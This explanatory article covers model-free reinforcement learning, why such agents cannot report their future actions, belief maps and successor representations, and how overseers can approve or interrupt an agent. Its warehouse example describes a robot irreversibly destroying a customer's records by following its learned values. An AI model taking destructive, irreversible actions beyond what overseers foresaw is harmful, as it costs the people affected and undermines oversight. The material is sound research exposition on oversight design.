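# Model-free reinforcement learning and the prediction of an agent's own future actions

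## What is a model-free agent, and what is said to be missing from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The designer sets the rewards so that a high total over time means the agent has done its task well.

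Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse. Its state might include which cell of the floor it is on, whether it is holding a box, and whether another robot blocks the aisle. It can drive one cell north, south, east or west, lift a box, or set one down. Setting a box down at the packing station earns a reward of 10, and every other action earns 0. The robot has to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

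Nearly all of the robot's moves earn no reward, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to which way to drive. Many methods therefore estimate future reward. The value function gives the total future reward the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. A Q-value gives the total it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy, for instance "at this junction, drive east, then carry on as usual".

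Later rewards count for less in these totals. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a delivery is worth 10 on the present move, 9 on the next and 8.1 on the one after. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total finite for an agent that never stops working, and it favours short routes over long ones. With a factor of 0, only the present move counts, so the robot has no reason to drive towards the station. With a factor of 1, and a task that ends with one delivery, every direction looks equally good, because a delivery some day is worth as much as a delivery now.

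### Learning without a model

A model-free agent learns to act without being given a world model or explicitly trained to build one. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and action.

Q-learning is the textbook case. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and after every move it corrects a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

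Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it got, and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount factor, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction.

Suppose the robot is holding a box one cell west of the packing station and drives east. The table's entry for that move is 4. The move earns 0 because the robot is still holding the box. The best action at the station is to set the box down, and its entry is 10. The entry for driving east should therefore be nearer to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It is 5 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the algorithm raises it by half that gap, to 6.5. If the robot keeps repeating the move and nothing else changes, the entry rises to 7.75, then about 8.4, and so on towards 9.

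This calculation used only the number 10 from the packing station. Any other state whose best action had a value of 10 would have produced the same 6.5, and the table does not record that driving east from this cell leads to the station.

Such a table can still guide an agent over many steps. Murphy illustrates this with a strip of three cells that has an exit at each end, where only the lower exit gives a reward, which is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the first run sets the value of moving down from the lowest cell to 1. The second run sets the value of moving down from the middle cell to 0.9, and the third sets it to 0.81 for the top cell. After that, an agent that always takes the higher-valued action moves straight to the reward from any cell. It only compares two numbers in each cell and needs no representation of the cells between it and the reward.

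For larger problems, engineers replace the table with a neural network, and the training program often stores past moves in a "replay buffer", each with its state, action, reward and next state. These records contain the information needed to predict consequences, but the algorithm uses them to correct values, and the finished agent does not consult them when it acts. Anyone who wants predictions has to add a way to produce them. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, added counters for how often each action led from one state to another, from which they could estimate the probability of each next state.

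The other large family of model-free methods adjusts the policy directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, divides model-free algorithms into value-based and policy optimization methods. In the second group, the policy is typically a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. In REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the robot completes a whole delivery run with its current policy. For each move, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from that point on and shifts the network's parameters to make the move more probable in that state. The larger the sum, the larger the shift. If the robot turned left at a junction and delivered its box twelve moves later, left becomes a little more probable there. If right is the shorter way, runs that turn right bring larger sums, and over many runs right should become the more probable choice. Many versions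 subtract a baseline, commonly the estimated value of the state, so that a move gains probability only when the run went better than expected. The algorithm never compares a predicted next state with the real one.

### What a model adds, and what the label leaves open

A model-based agent has a world model and uses it to choose actions or to learn. When it uses the model to choose, which Murphy calls decision-time planning, it simulates possible courses of action and scores each by the reward it would bring. It then takes the first action of the best one, observes where it has ended up, and starts again. The warehouse robot would try out two routes inside its model, find that the direct one runs into another robot at the third cell, and go round by the north aisle. Before it moves at all it has a list of the actions it expects to take and of the states it expects to pass through. (It may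 revise both on the next step.)

Planning this way takes computation. The robot's six actions already allow 7,776 different sequences of five moves, so practical planners evaluate only some of them. Model-free methods avoid this computation but need a lot of experience. Murphy mentions a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The tradeoff can be worthwhile where simulated practice is easy to generate, since nobody has to construct a model.

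The distinction between model-free and model-based agents is not always sharp. Some model-based agents use their model only during training, to generate imaginary runs from which an ordinary policy learns. Murphy calls this background planning. After training, such an agent may act straight from its policy and look ahead no more than a model-free agent does.

The label "model-free" describes how an agent was trained and leaves open what it has learned. A table of Q-values can hold only Q-values, but a large neural network can in principle compute whatever helps it earn reward, including predictions. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) cites work on a network that had learned, through model-free training, to propose and evaluate future actions internally. Murphy also notes a theoretical result that any agent that can learn to achieve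 any multi-step goal it is given must have implicitly learned a world model.

### Ashton and Franklin's claims

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, use the simpler picture, in which the policy is fixed once training ends and the agent then chooses each action by "looking up" what the policy gives for the current state. (The paper appeared online in January 2025, but its copyright line is from 2022 and it still treats the EU's AI Act as a draft.) They mainly argue that such an agent can have intentions, but they also make three claims about what it cannot do. These claims are easy to confuse with one another and need different evidence.

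One prediction they say a model-free agent cannot make is how its actions will change the world. The warehouse robot drives east because east has the highest number, without predicting that it will end up at the packing station.

A model-free agent also cannot, on its own, tell anyone what it will do in the future. If the warehouse manager asks one morning whether the robot will use the north aisle within its next twenty moves, the policy contains no answer that the robot could give. An observer with a copy of the policy and a simulator of the warehouse might still be able to find out.

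Ashton and Franklin's last claim is that it is hard, in general, to stop such an agent from behaving intentionally, and their concern is intentional harm. For example, they think the instruction "do not lie" is difficult to communicate to a model-free agent and hard for it to obey. They hedge this claim ("it seems difficult") more than their claim about prediction. It also assumes that the agent can have intentions, which they argue separately.

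Ashton and Franklin reach these conclusions by reasoning about how the algorithms work, without running an experiment on an agent. Their two claims about prediction look right for an agent with a table of Q-values, but for neural networks they are stronger than the argument supports. Sequeira and Gervasio had made a similar point more carefully, writing that a trained agent "does not explicitly reason about its future to select actions" and at most has the information that one action is preferable to another, without the reason why. A network could fit that description and still have picked up some predictive ability during training, which Ashton and Franklin rule out by writing "cannot".

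### The comparison with fast thinking

The "System 1" in Ashton and Franklin's title comes from psychology. Daniel Kahneman popularised the idea that people think with a fast, effortless System 1, which reacts by intuition, and a slow System 2, which analyses and can correct System 1. Ashton and Franklin associate model-free agents with System 1 and model-based agents with System 2. They draw on Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a person meets a familiar situation and remembers the response without retracing the steps that first led to it. They say a policy works in exactly this way.

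They present the link as a new framework, but it has some history. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) had already credited earlier work with the view that System 1 is more model-free and System 2 more model-based. The simulated agents in that paper used model-based methods for both systems, so the pairing is optional.

Ashton and Franklin warn readers outside psychology that "the reality is messier" than the two-system picture. Its proponents don't agree on what belongs to each system, or on whether System 2 starts only when System 1 runs into a problem or both run in parallel. Some critics suspect that slow thinking is just more of the same processing as fast thinking. Ashton and Franklin conclude that an algorithm gains no scientific standing from resembling one of the systems, and that the distinction is useful only for what it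 contributes to a design.

Comparing a model-free agent to human fast thinking also makes the agent sound more able to report what it will do next than Ashton and Franklin's account allows. A person who drives home out of habit can usually still tell a passenger where the next turn will be, because people can also think slowly and deliberately. Ashton and Franklin grant that several processes may inform any human decision, whereas a typical reinforcement learning agent has only its policy to go on.

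An agent can also think slowly without foresight. Hanna and Corrado, who also liken model-free learning to System 1, study an agent that can take "thought actions", which earn no reward and leave the environment unchanged but change which part of its policy the agent follows next. In their example, the agent is in a row of ten cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Its policy initially has one sub-policy that always moves away from the goal and another that moves towards it. After one round of an idealised version of model-free training, an agent in the bad sub-policy has learned to take a thought action first, switch to the good one, and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, the bad sub-policy has itself improved, and the agent walks right without thinking. Thinking helped the agent for a while, but it never involved predicting the next cell.

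## Why can it not report its future actions or their effects?

The warehouse manager might ask the robot what it will do now, what it will do five moves from now, what its next move will change, and why it is about to make that move. A model-free agent's policy contains an answer only to the first question, whereas a person who can answer one of them can usually answer the others.

The robot would have to predict the next state to say what the move will change, and nobody trained it to do that. It also can't say what its fifth move will be without knowing which state it will be in by then, even though its policy has an action for that state.

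### The missing factor

The probability that the agent will take action b after k more moves is a sum over all the states it might be in by then:

P(b after k moves) = Σₓ P(x after k moves | s, a) × π(b | x)

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes now, and x runs over the possible later states. The policy gives π(b | x), the probability of choosing b in state x. The agent lacks the other factor, P(x after k moves | s, a), the probability that it will be in state x k moves after taking action a in state s.

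Suppose the robot is driving east into a junction. The aisle beyond is clear 80% of the time, and another robot blocks it the other 20%. If the aisle is clear, the policy continues east with probability 0.95, and if it is blocked, with probability 0.1. The probability that the robot's next move is also east is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. In a busier warehouse, where another robot blocks the aisle half the time, the same policy gives a probability of only 0.525, so neither figure can be worked out from the policy alone.

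For later moves, the missing factor is a chain of probabilities, with one link for each step from state to state. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives the formula for one link. The probability of moving from one state to another is the policy's probability of taking an action multiplied by the environment's probability that the action leads there, summed over all available actions. Predicting the fifth move requires a link for every move before it, and the policy provides only the action probabilities, not the environment's probabilities.

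Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) also say in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that even with access to the policy, nobody can directly compute the distribution of future actions, because the future states are unknown. They distinguish two forecasting tasks, both of which need information about future states. Action prediction estimates the probability of a whole sequence of actions over the next several steps, such as "east, east, lift". Event prediction estimates the probability that an event will happen at least once within a set number of steps, such as a self-driving car running a red light within a minute.

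The missing factor makes no difference when the policy gives the same action in every state the agent could reach. For example, a robot that drives north in every state will still be driving north in five moves. Useful policies are rarely like this, because a policy is meant to respond to the situation.

Ashton and Franklin illustrate the problem with an example from Herbert Simon. A woman has solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, and wants to explain her solution. She can't explain it without the puzzle in front of her or a mental model of it, and her friends need one or the other to follow her. Ashton and Franklin infer that any tool for explaining a model-free agent's behaviour needs a model of the world, and that a truly accurate tool needs the environment in which the agent trained. This fits the formula, because a model supplies the factor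 that the policy lacks. An observer's simulator could also supply that factor, so the model doesn't have to be inside the agent.

### What a Q-value leaves out

A finished Q-table generally does not show which future actions and effects its values depend on. The Q-value for driving east estimates the total reward the robot will receive after driving east, so it depends on what happens later. But it is a single number, and different futures can produce the same total.

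Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that it is impossible in general for a model-free agent to report its future actions or their effects. Their proof uses a decision problem with two moves and no discounting. The agent first moves up to an upper branch or down to a lower one, and earns nothing. Moving in the same direction again earns 2, and switching direction earns 1. The best route through either branch earns 2, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2.

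A value of 2 at the start fits two different futures, up-up and down-down, and the value alone is not enough to distinguish them. Yau and colleagues derive from this the theorem that if a decision problem has several optimal policies, no method applied after training can recover the expected future from the values. They add that this rules out predicting an agent's behaviour from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

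The proof supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that "general methods for post-hoc explanations of this nature are impossible", because it covers only a single Q-value. Someone who has the whole Q-table and knows where each move leads can predict much more. If the agent first goes up, its next options have values of 2 for up and 1 for down, so an agent that picks the higher value will go up again. The two first moves are tied, and the agent's tie-breaking rule determines which it takes. But these predictions require knowing where the moves lead, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

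The theorem also assumes that several policies are optimal, so Yau and colleagues' proof does not apply when only one is. If going up twice earned 3 instead of 2, for example, only one route would be best, and anyone who knew the layout and the rewards could identify it from the value at the start.

But Q-values can be ambiguous even without ties, because a Q-value is an average and many different sets of outcomes have the same average. Suppose a state has only one available action, the task ends after it, and its Q-value is 5. The action might earn 5 every time, or it might earn 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The Q-tables for these two versions are identical, so having the whole table doesn't help. (This assumes that the learning rate shrinks during training, so that the entry for the uncertain version settles at 5 instead of fluctuating.) If the 0 stands for a collision, the manager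 would want to know which version the robot is in.

Yau and colleagues also want to know which future states contributed to a Q-value during training. Simulating the finished agent might not reveal them, because an agent that learned from poor or outdated experience may have Q-values that depend on states it will never reach.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues address this by recording the information while the agent is learning. Alongside the Q-table, the training program keeps what they call a belief map, H. For each pair of state and action, H(s, a) is a table with one entry for every state-action pair in the problem. Each entry estimates how often the agent will visit that pair if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later visits discounted by the same factor as the rewards.

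Every time the algorithm corrects a Q-value, it makes a matching correction to the belief map:

new H(s, a) = old H(s, a) + η × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − old H(s, a)]

The symbols s′, η and γ mean the same as in the Q-learning rule. The term 1(s, a), which replaces the reward, is a table with a 1 for the pair the agent has just visited and a 0 everywhere else. The action a\* is the one with the highest Q-value in s′, so the belief map update uses the same next action as the Q-learning update.

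Suppose the warehouse robot is again one cell west of the packing station with a box, and both of its tables start from zero. After some practice at the station, it has learned that setting the box down earns 10 and ends the run. The belief map for that move contains a single 1, for the move itself. The robot now drives east to the station several times, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The belief map for driving east changes as follows, together with the Q-value:

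| Updates so far | Entry for driving east from this cell | Entry for setting down at the station | Q-value of driving east |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 6.75 |
| many | near 1 | near 0.9 | near 9 |

In every row, the Q-value is the entry for setting down multiplied by the reward of 10. (Driving east earns nothing, so its entry adds nothing.) Yau and colleagues call a belief map consistent with the Q-values when this holds throughout the problem:

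Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

The sum runs over all pairs of a state x and an action b, and R(x, b) is the reward for that pair. When the condition holds, the belief map splits the Q-value exactly into the future visits that make it up. The robot's Q-value of 9 for driving east consists of one delivery at the packing station, one move away.

Yau and colleagues prove that the condition holds after every update if both tables start at zero. At the start, both sides of the equation are 0. Suppose they are equal before some update. The update replaces the old H(s, a) with a weighted average of itself and a new target, which combines a 1 for the current state and action with the map for the next move. Multiplying every entry in that average by its reward and adding the results turns the old map into the old Q-value, the 1 into the reward just earned, and the next move's map into its Q-value.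 This gives the Q-learning update, so the two sides stay equal. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action. A belief map that starts from random numbers can disagree with the Q-values at first, though Yau and colleagues expect it to converge on the true visit counts.

The guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because the proof requires the predicted visits and the Q-values to match at the start, and engineers start networks from random weights. Correcting a network's output for one state also changes its outputs for other states, and the belief-map network may not change in the same way as the Q-value network, a difficulty the paper doesn't discuss. Yau and colleagues still expect a well-tuned belief network to settle on a good fit, as deep Q-learning does when it works.

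The belief map doesn't affect what the agent learns or does. It is learned during the same training as the Q-values, for people to read, and an agent trained without one can't derive it from its Q-values afterward. The map also takes a lot of space. One of Yau and colleagues' test problems has 162 states and two actions, and therefore 324 Q-values, but a complete belief map for it has 104,976 entries.

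### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

The three problems on which Yau and colleagues tried belief maps are standard exercises in reinforcement learning.

In blackjack, the agent draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and tries to beat the dealer without going over 21. The result depends partly on the dealer's hidden cards, so the same situation can lead to different rewards. Yau and colleagues handled this by adding four final states, one for going over 21 and three for winning, tying or losing after sticking. They trained the agent on 500,000 games. With a total of 10 against a dealer's 7, the belief map for hitting gave most weight to high totals and peaked at 20. One would expect this of an agent that keeps drawing until it has a good hand, in a game where all the face cards count 10.

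They also trained a worse agent on a small, fixed set of stored moves. With a total of 7 against a dealer's 5, this agent tended to stick too early, and its belief map gave greater weight to going bust after a hit. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the risk can only come from further hits. The map was a poor forecast of what a sensible player should expect, but it explained well why this agent stuck, because it showed what the agent had learned from its limited experience.

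Cartpole is a control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues compared the belief maps with forward simulations, in which they ran the agent and recorded where it went. Simulations from the same starting point always take the same course, but the belief map was spread over many more states. Yau and colleagues think this is because a tiny difference in the starting position can greatly change what happens later, and the agent receives only a coarse version of the position. The pole's angle, for example, is given only as one of six ranges. The agent therefore can't distinguish many different starts, and its Q-values average over all of them. The belief map is a better guide to the future states reflected in the Q-values, but a simulation better predicts a particular run.

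In the taxi problem, the agent drives around obstacles on a grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, the belief map shows several possible routes overlaid, including the way out and the way back. As the taxi proceeds, only a single shortest path remains. Yau and colleagues also subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one, to show which future visits would differ. In one position, the result showed two distinct routes of equal value, an example of the ambiguity in their theorem. In another, it showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in the same state.

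Yau and colleagues checked numerically that the tabular agents' belief maps reproduced the Q-values. The deep agents' maps had no such guarantee, and their contrasts were noticeably fuzzier, though the researchers found them similar in content. Nearly all of this evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. They didn't measure whether belief maps helped people forecast the agent's actions. They acknowledge that the method suits small problems whose states are easy to draw, and warn that a wrong map for a deep agent could lead people to blame the wrong party or "correct" behaviour that was already fine.

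### Consequences and reasons

An earlier method uses simulation to explain an agent's behavior. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that people usually ask why someone did one thing rather than another. In its example, an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it meets a wall and then up.

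To answer, the program builds a policy for the route the user has in mind by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions in the question. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The program then runs this policy and the agent's own in a model of the environment, which it learns separately if nobody has supplied one. It translates the states along each route into concepts the user understands, such as "next to the monster", and reports the differences.

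van der Waa and colleagues showed example explanations to 82 people and asked which helped them most to understand the agent. People tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy over explanations of a single action, and to prefer more information over less. The researchers note that the best single move in such a small grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of it look trivial. The survey measured what people liked. It couldn't show whether the explanations were true of an agent.

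A simulation may not explain why a model-free agent made its choice. It shows what the choice will lead to, but the agent did not consult it when choosing. The badly trained blackjack player stuck early because its Q-values gave too much weight to going bust, and a simulation with realistic cards would not show that. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) object that the method's explanations are not connected to the calculation that produced the agent's preference. They add that running simulations whenever someone wants an explanation can take a lot of computation or be impossible.

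Lin and colleagues change the agent itself. For each action, their agent first predicts the future totals of several features its designers chose. In a moon-landing game, these include the change in distance to the landing site, the use of the engines and whether the craft lands safely. A second network then calculates the action's Q-value from these predictions alone, so the agent can prefer one action to another only if its predictions for them differ.

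In the simplest version, the Q-value is a weighted sum. Suppose that firing the main engine, compared with doing nothing, raises the predicted chance of a safe landing by 0.4 and predicted fuel use by 3 units. If a safe landing has a weight of 10 and a unit of fuel has a weight of −1, the landing contributes +4 and the fuel −3, so firing's Q-value is higher by 1. These two contributions fully account for the preference. When the second network is not a simple sum, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients to divide the difference in Q-values among the features. If there are too many features to read, they report the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

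This design is circular because the predictions are about the agent's own policy, which depends on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that training still converges for tables under certain conditions, including that the features carry enough information. For networks, they have no such proof and rely on experiments in three games. An agent whose predictions were accurate could tell the manager what a move should change and why it prefers that move. Its designers would have trained it to predict consequences, so it is not a counterexample to Ashton and Franklin's claim, which is about agents without such training.

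### Successor representations and general value functions

Belief maps closely resemble a much older idea. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes each state by the states that tend to follow it. The entry M(s, j) is the expected number of visits to state j for an agent that starts in s and follows its policy, again with a discount for later visits. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) gives the learning rule:

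new M(s, j) = old M(s, j) + η × [1(s = j) + γ × M(s′, j) − old M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if the agent is in state j and 0 otherwise. This rule is almost the same as the belief-map rule, except that it counts visits to states instead of state-action pairs and has no step that picks the action with the highest Q-value. Yau and colleagues, who acknowledge the resemblance, added that step so that the map would agree with one particular agent's Q-values. Researchers mostly use successor representations to help agents learn.

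*Predictive representations* (2024) gives a maze example that Murphy also uses. From one cell, an agent that moves at random has an entry of 5.97 for a neighbouring cell and 0.16 for a cell further along the way to the goal. Under the optimal policy, the same entries are 1.0 and 0.66. The random agent keeps wandering back to the neighbouring cell, so its expected number of visits is well above 1. The optimal agent passes through each cell on its route once, and its entries shrink with distance because of the discount.

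This representation is useful mainly because it separates where the agent goes from the reward it receives there. To calculate the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward in the corresponding state and adds up the results. If the rewards change, repeating this calculation immediately gives the new values. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary value function, which the agent would have to relearn from scratch.

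Whether an agent with a successor representation is still model-free depends on the definition. It learns with the same kind of update as a model-free agent, and it has no predictor of the next state. But *Predictive representations* describes the successor representation as a compiled form of the environment's transition probabilities, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places it among "multi-step model-based" methods. Under either definition, someone has deliberately trained the agent to predict states, which is more than Ashton and Franklin assume.

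Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, generalised the idea from visits to almost any measurable quantity. An ordinary value function predicts future reward. A general value function has the same form, but the designer chooses the policy the prediction is about, the signal to add up, the rule for when to stop, and a final amount to add at that point. In a board game, a signal of 1 per move and a final amount of 0 would predict how many more moves the game will last.

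The warehouse manager might want to know whether the robot will enter the north aisle before its next delivery. An engineer can set the running signal to 0 and stop the count when the robot enters the aisle or delivers its box, with a final amount of 1 for the aisle and 0 for the delivery. The expected total is then the probability that the robot enters the aisle first. The robot can learn this number by trial and error and look it up at any moment, without simulating anything. A deadline such as "within twenty moves" is harder to handle because the stopping rule depends on the state, so the state would have to include a count of the moves.

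If the engineer instead adds up a discounted 1 for every visit to the aisle, the total can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a probability. For this reason, Chung and colleagues define event prediction as the probability that an event occurs at least once within a fixed number of steps.

Sutton and colleagues tested their design on a mobile robot with sensors for light, heat, sound and magnetic fields, among others. They chose to learn predictions partly because such a robot is hard to model by hand. Its magnetic readings, for instance, could change with the operation of data servers in the next room. Many small learners ran in parallel, each learning the answer to a different question. A learner could also learn about a policy that the robot wasn't following, from the short stretches when the robot happened to act as that policy would. A robot with this design could therefore learn, while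 doing something else, to predict whether its light sensor would read high after it followed a wall to the end.

### What these predictions omit

A learned prediction covers only what somebody chose to track. If the warehouse robot's state doesn't include whether a person is standing in the aisle, no belief map or successor representation over those states can show that the robot will frighten people. General value functions are more flexible, but an engineer still has to think of each question beforehand. A learned predictor of harm has the same limitation, because it needs examples of whatever its designers count as harm. Lin and colleagues concede that people must supply the features, but argue that the benefit is worth the effort in many applications.

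Tracking the right quantity may not be enough if the agent rarely encounters it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses neural networks to predict the future totals of learned features and the reward that goes with each feature. To train these networks, it oversamples experiences with rare rewards. Serious accidents would also be rare, and a robot that has never had one has no such experience to oversample.

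Most of these predictions also lose the order of events. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) calls the standard successor representation "time-collapsed". Suppose the robot should sound its horn before it enters an aisle. Without discounting, a map that predicts one visit to "sound horn" and one to "enter aisle" is the same whichever comes first. Discounting helps only a little. With a factor of 0.9, an entry of 0.81 could mean that a visit is certain to happen in two moves or that it has a 90% chance of happening on the next move. The entries also don't show which events happen on the same run. If two aisles each have an entry of 0.5, the robot might use exactly one of them on every run, or both of them on half its runs.

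Some of this information can be recovered in small problems. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) writes the complete table, with a row for every state, as M = (I − γP)⁻¹, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states in one step under the policy and I is the identity matrix. Anyone who has the complete and exact table can solve this equation for P. Multiplying P by itself then gives the distribution of states several moves ahead, the missing factor in the formula for later actions. The row for the current state isn't enough, and the calculation is practical only when the table is small and accurate.

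All of this assumes that the policy stays the same. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) states that relearning the rewards is sufficient only for a fixed policy. Suppose the manager moves the packing station to the far end of the north aisle. The old map, multiplied by the new rewards, correctly shows that the robot's current habits are now worth very little. Once the robot retrains and starts to use the north aisle, the old map is wrong about where it goes. Even before retraining, the map was wrong as a forecast of what the robot would do afterward.

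*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes more general methods that separate the predictions from any single policy. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the "default representation", which can be used to calculate the best achievable values for any set of rewards at the end of a task. That calculation requires knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state, which an agent without a world model would first have to obtain.

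## Which safety measures need the agent to look ahead?

Suppose the warehouse robot is fetching a parcel when it finds a crate blocking the aisle. It lifts the crate, drives one cell east and sets the crate down in the nearest empty cell. It has done each of these things thousands of times without trouble. But this cell is the feed plate of a cardboard compactor, which starts as soon as something rests on the plate, and the crate holds a customer's only copy of some paper records. Once the robot lets go of the crate, nobody can recover the records.

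This route has the higher Q-value. If the robot clears the crate away, it can deliver its parcel on its eighth move, but if it goes round by another aisle, it can't deliver until its twelfth. With a reward of 10 for the delivery and a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-value is about 4.8 for clearing the crate and about 3.1 for going round. Neither value includes the loss of the records, because the designer attached no penalty to it.

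The manager might try to prevent the loss by approving the robot's course of action before it starts, or by interrupting the robot partway through. The robot might also avoid the compactor on its own. If all of that fails, the manager will at least want to find out what happened. These measures need different predictions, not all of which have to come from the robot.

### Approval before the first move

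To approve a course of action in advance, the manager needs to know all three moves before the robot makes any of them. Chung and colleagues call this action prediction. The manager also needs to know that the crate will end up on the compactor, because "lift, east, set down" describes much of the robot's other work too.

A robot that plans with a good world model has both pieces of information before it moves. A purely model-free robot can propose only its next action, so the manager would get separate requests to lift a crate, to drive east and to set the crate down. Each looks routine, so the manager will probably grant all three unless they remember what is in that cell.

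Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has to predict Hugh's opinion but not what the compactor will do, because Hugh would consider that. If Hugh knows the floor plan, he will give a low rating to setting the crate down there, and Arthur will do something else.

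This requires the overseer to look ahead instead of the agent, so the agent can't take account of consequences the overseer fails to foresee. Christiano points out that Arthur may miss good actions, since an optimal agent could make decisions whose benefits Hugh can't anticipate. Hugh can also fail to anticipate harm. If nobody has told him about the compactor, he will rate "set down" as highly as he would anywhere else.

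Approving one action at a time can also fail when the overseer knows about the danger, if an earlier action has made the harm unavoidable. Suppose a gate closes behind the robot as it drives east, and the robot can't hold the crate for long. By the time it asks to set the crate down, the compactor is the only place left to put it. To prevent this, the manager would have had to think two moves ahead and refuse the drive east.

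Even if the manager approves a whole plan, the robot may not follow it. If its policy chooses each of the three expected actions with a probability of 0.9, the robot carries out the full sequence only 73% of the time. A planner may also revise its plan after every move. The manager would therefore have to require the robot to stop and ask again whenever it departs from the approved plan.

### Interruption

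A stop button works on any robot, but someone has to know when to press it. That requires event prediction, which here means estimating, in time to stop the robot, whether the crate will reach the compactor within the next few moves.

Suppose each move takes two seconds and the manager needs five seconds to notice an alarm and press the button. The crate lands on the compactor six seconds after the robot starts to lift it, so the alarm has to sound within the first second, while the robot is still taking hold of the crate. An alarm that responds to the first visibly dangerous action would sound at four seconds, when the robot begins to set the crate down, and the manager would stop the robot three seconds after the crate had landed.

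An automatic stop could react almost instantly, so it would need to look only one move ahead. This is the idea behind a shield, a component that blocks actions that could break a stated safety rule. People react more slowly, so they need a longer forecast to interrupt the agent in time. An outside observer with a simulator could provide that forecast, so interruption doesn't strictly require the agent itself to look ahead.

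The forecast also has to be accurate, especially when accidents are rare. Suppose one run in a thousand ends at the compactor, and a predictor catches 95% of those runs but raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. In a thousand runs, the manager would get about 21 alarms, only one of them real. Stopping the robot every time would lose a lot of deliveries, but a manager who gets used to false alarms may ignore the real one.

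### Harms that training did not include

The manager would have less to do if the robot avoided the compactor on its own. But a model-free learner changes its values only in response to the rewards it receives, so it normally has to experience a harm, or a penalty that stands for it, before it learns to avoid that harm.

Before any accident, the robot's Q-value for setting the crate down on the compactor is about 5.9, the discounted value of the delivery that follows. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 20 for crushing a crate. The robot crushes one, and with a learning rate of 0.5 its Q-value for that action falls to about −4.1. The next time it reaches that cell with a crate, it should carry the crate elsewhere. This correction is quick, but the Q-table did not reflect the penalty until the robot had crushed a crate.

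The designer can protect the real records by training the robot in a simulator. The robot still has to crush a crate there, or at least drop one on a cell with a penalty. The penalty doesn't need to be large in this example. It falls on the third move, so it counts for 0.81 of its size when the robot decides whether to lift the crate, and any penalty above about 2 makes the longer route more attractive. The hard part is thinking of the compactor beforehand, or choosing a broader penalty, such as one for changes that the robot can't undo.

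A neural network may learn from fewer accidents than a table because it generalises. If the robot was penalised for dropping crates into a waste chute, its network might also give a low value to dropping them on the compactor. But this depends on whether the network represents the two situations similarly, and it may represent the feed plate more like ordinary floor.

A model-based robot can also avoid the first accident by combining facts that it learned separately. It may have seen the compactor flatten empty boxes, and its designer may have told it that damaged crates are costly. It can then work out that putting a crate on the feed plate would be a costly mistake, without ever having made it. It needs both facts. With no experience of compactors, its model would predict that the crate will sit there safely. If it didn't know that damaged crates are costly, it would foresee the crushed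 crate and go ahead anyway.

The difference matters more when the warehouse changes after training. Suppose the cell was ordinary floor while the robot trained, and the company installs the compactor a month after the robot starts work. The Q-value of 5.9 was a reasonable estimate of the consequences when the robot learned it. If the policy is fixed once training ends, as Ashton and Franklin assume, the robot will keep crushing crates until somebody retrains it.

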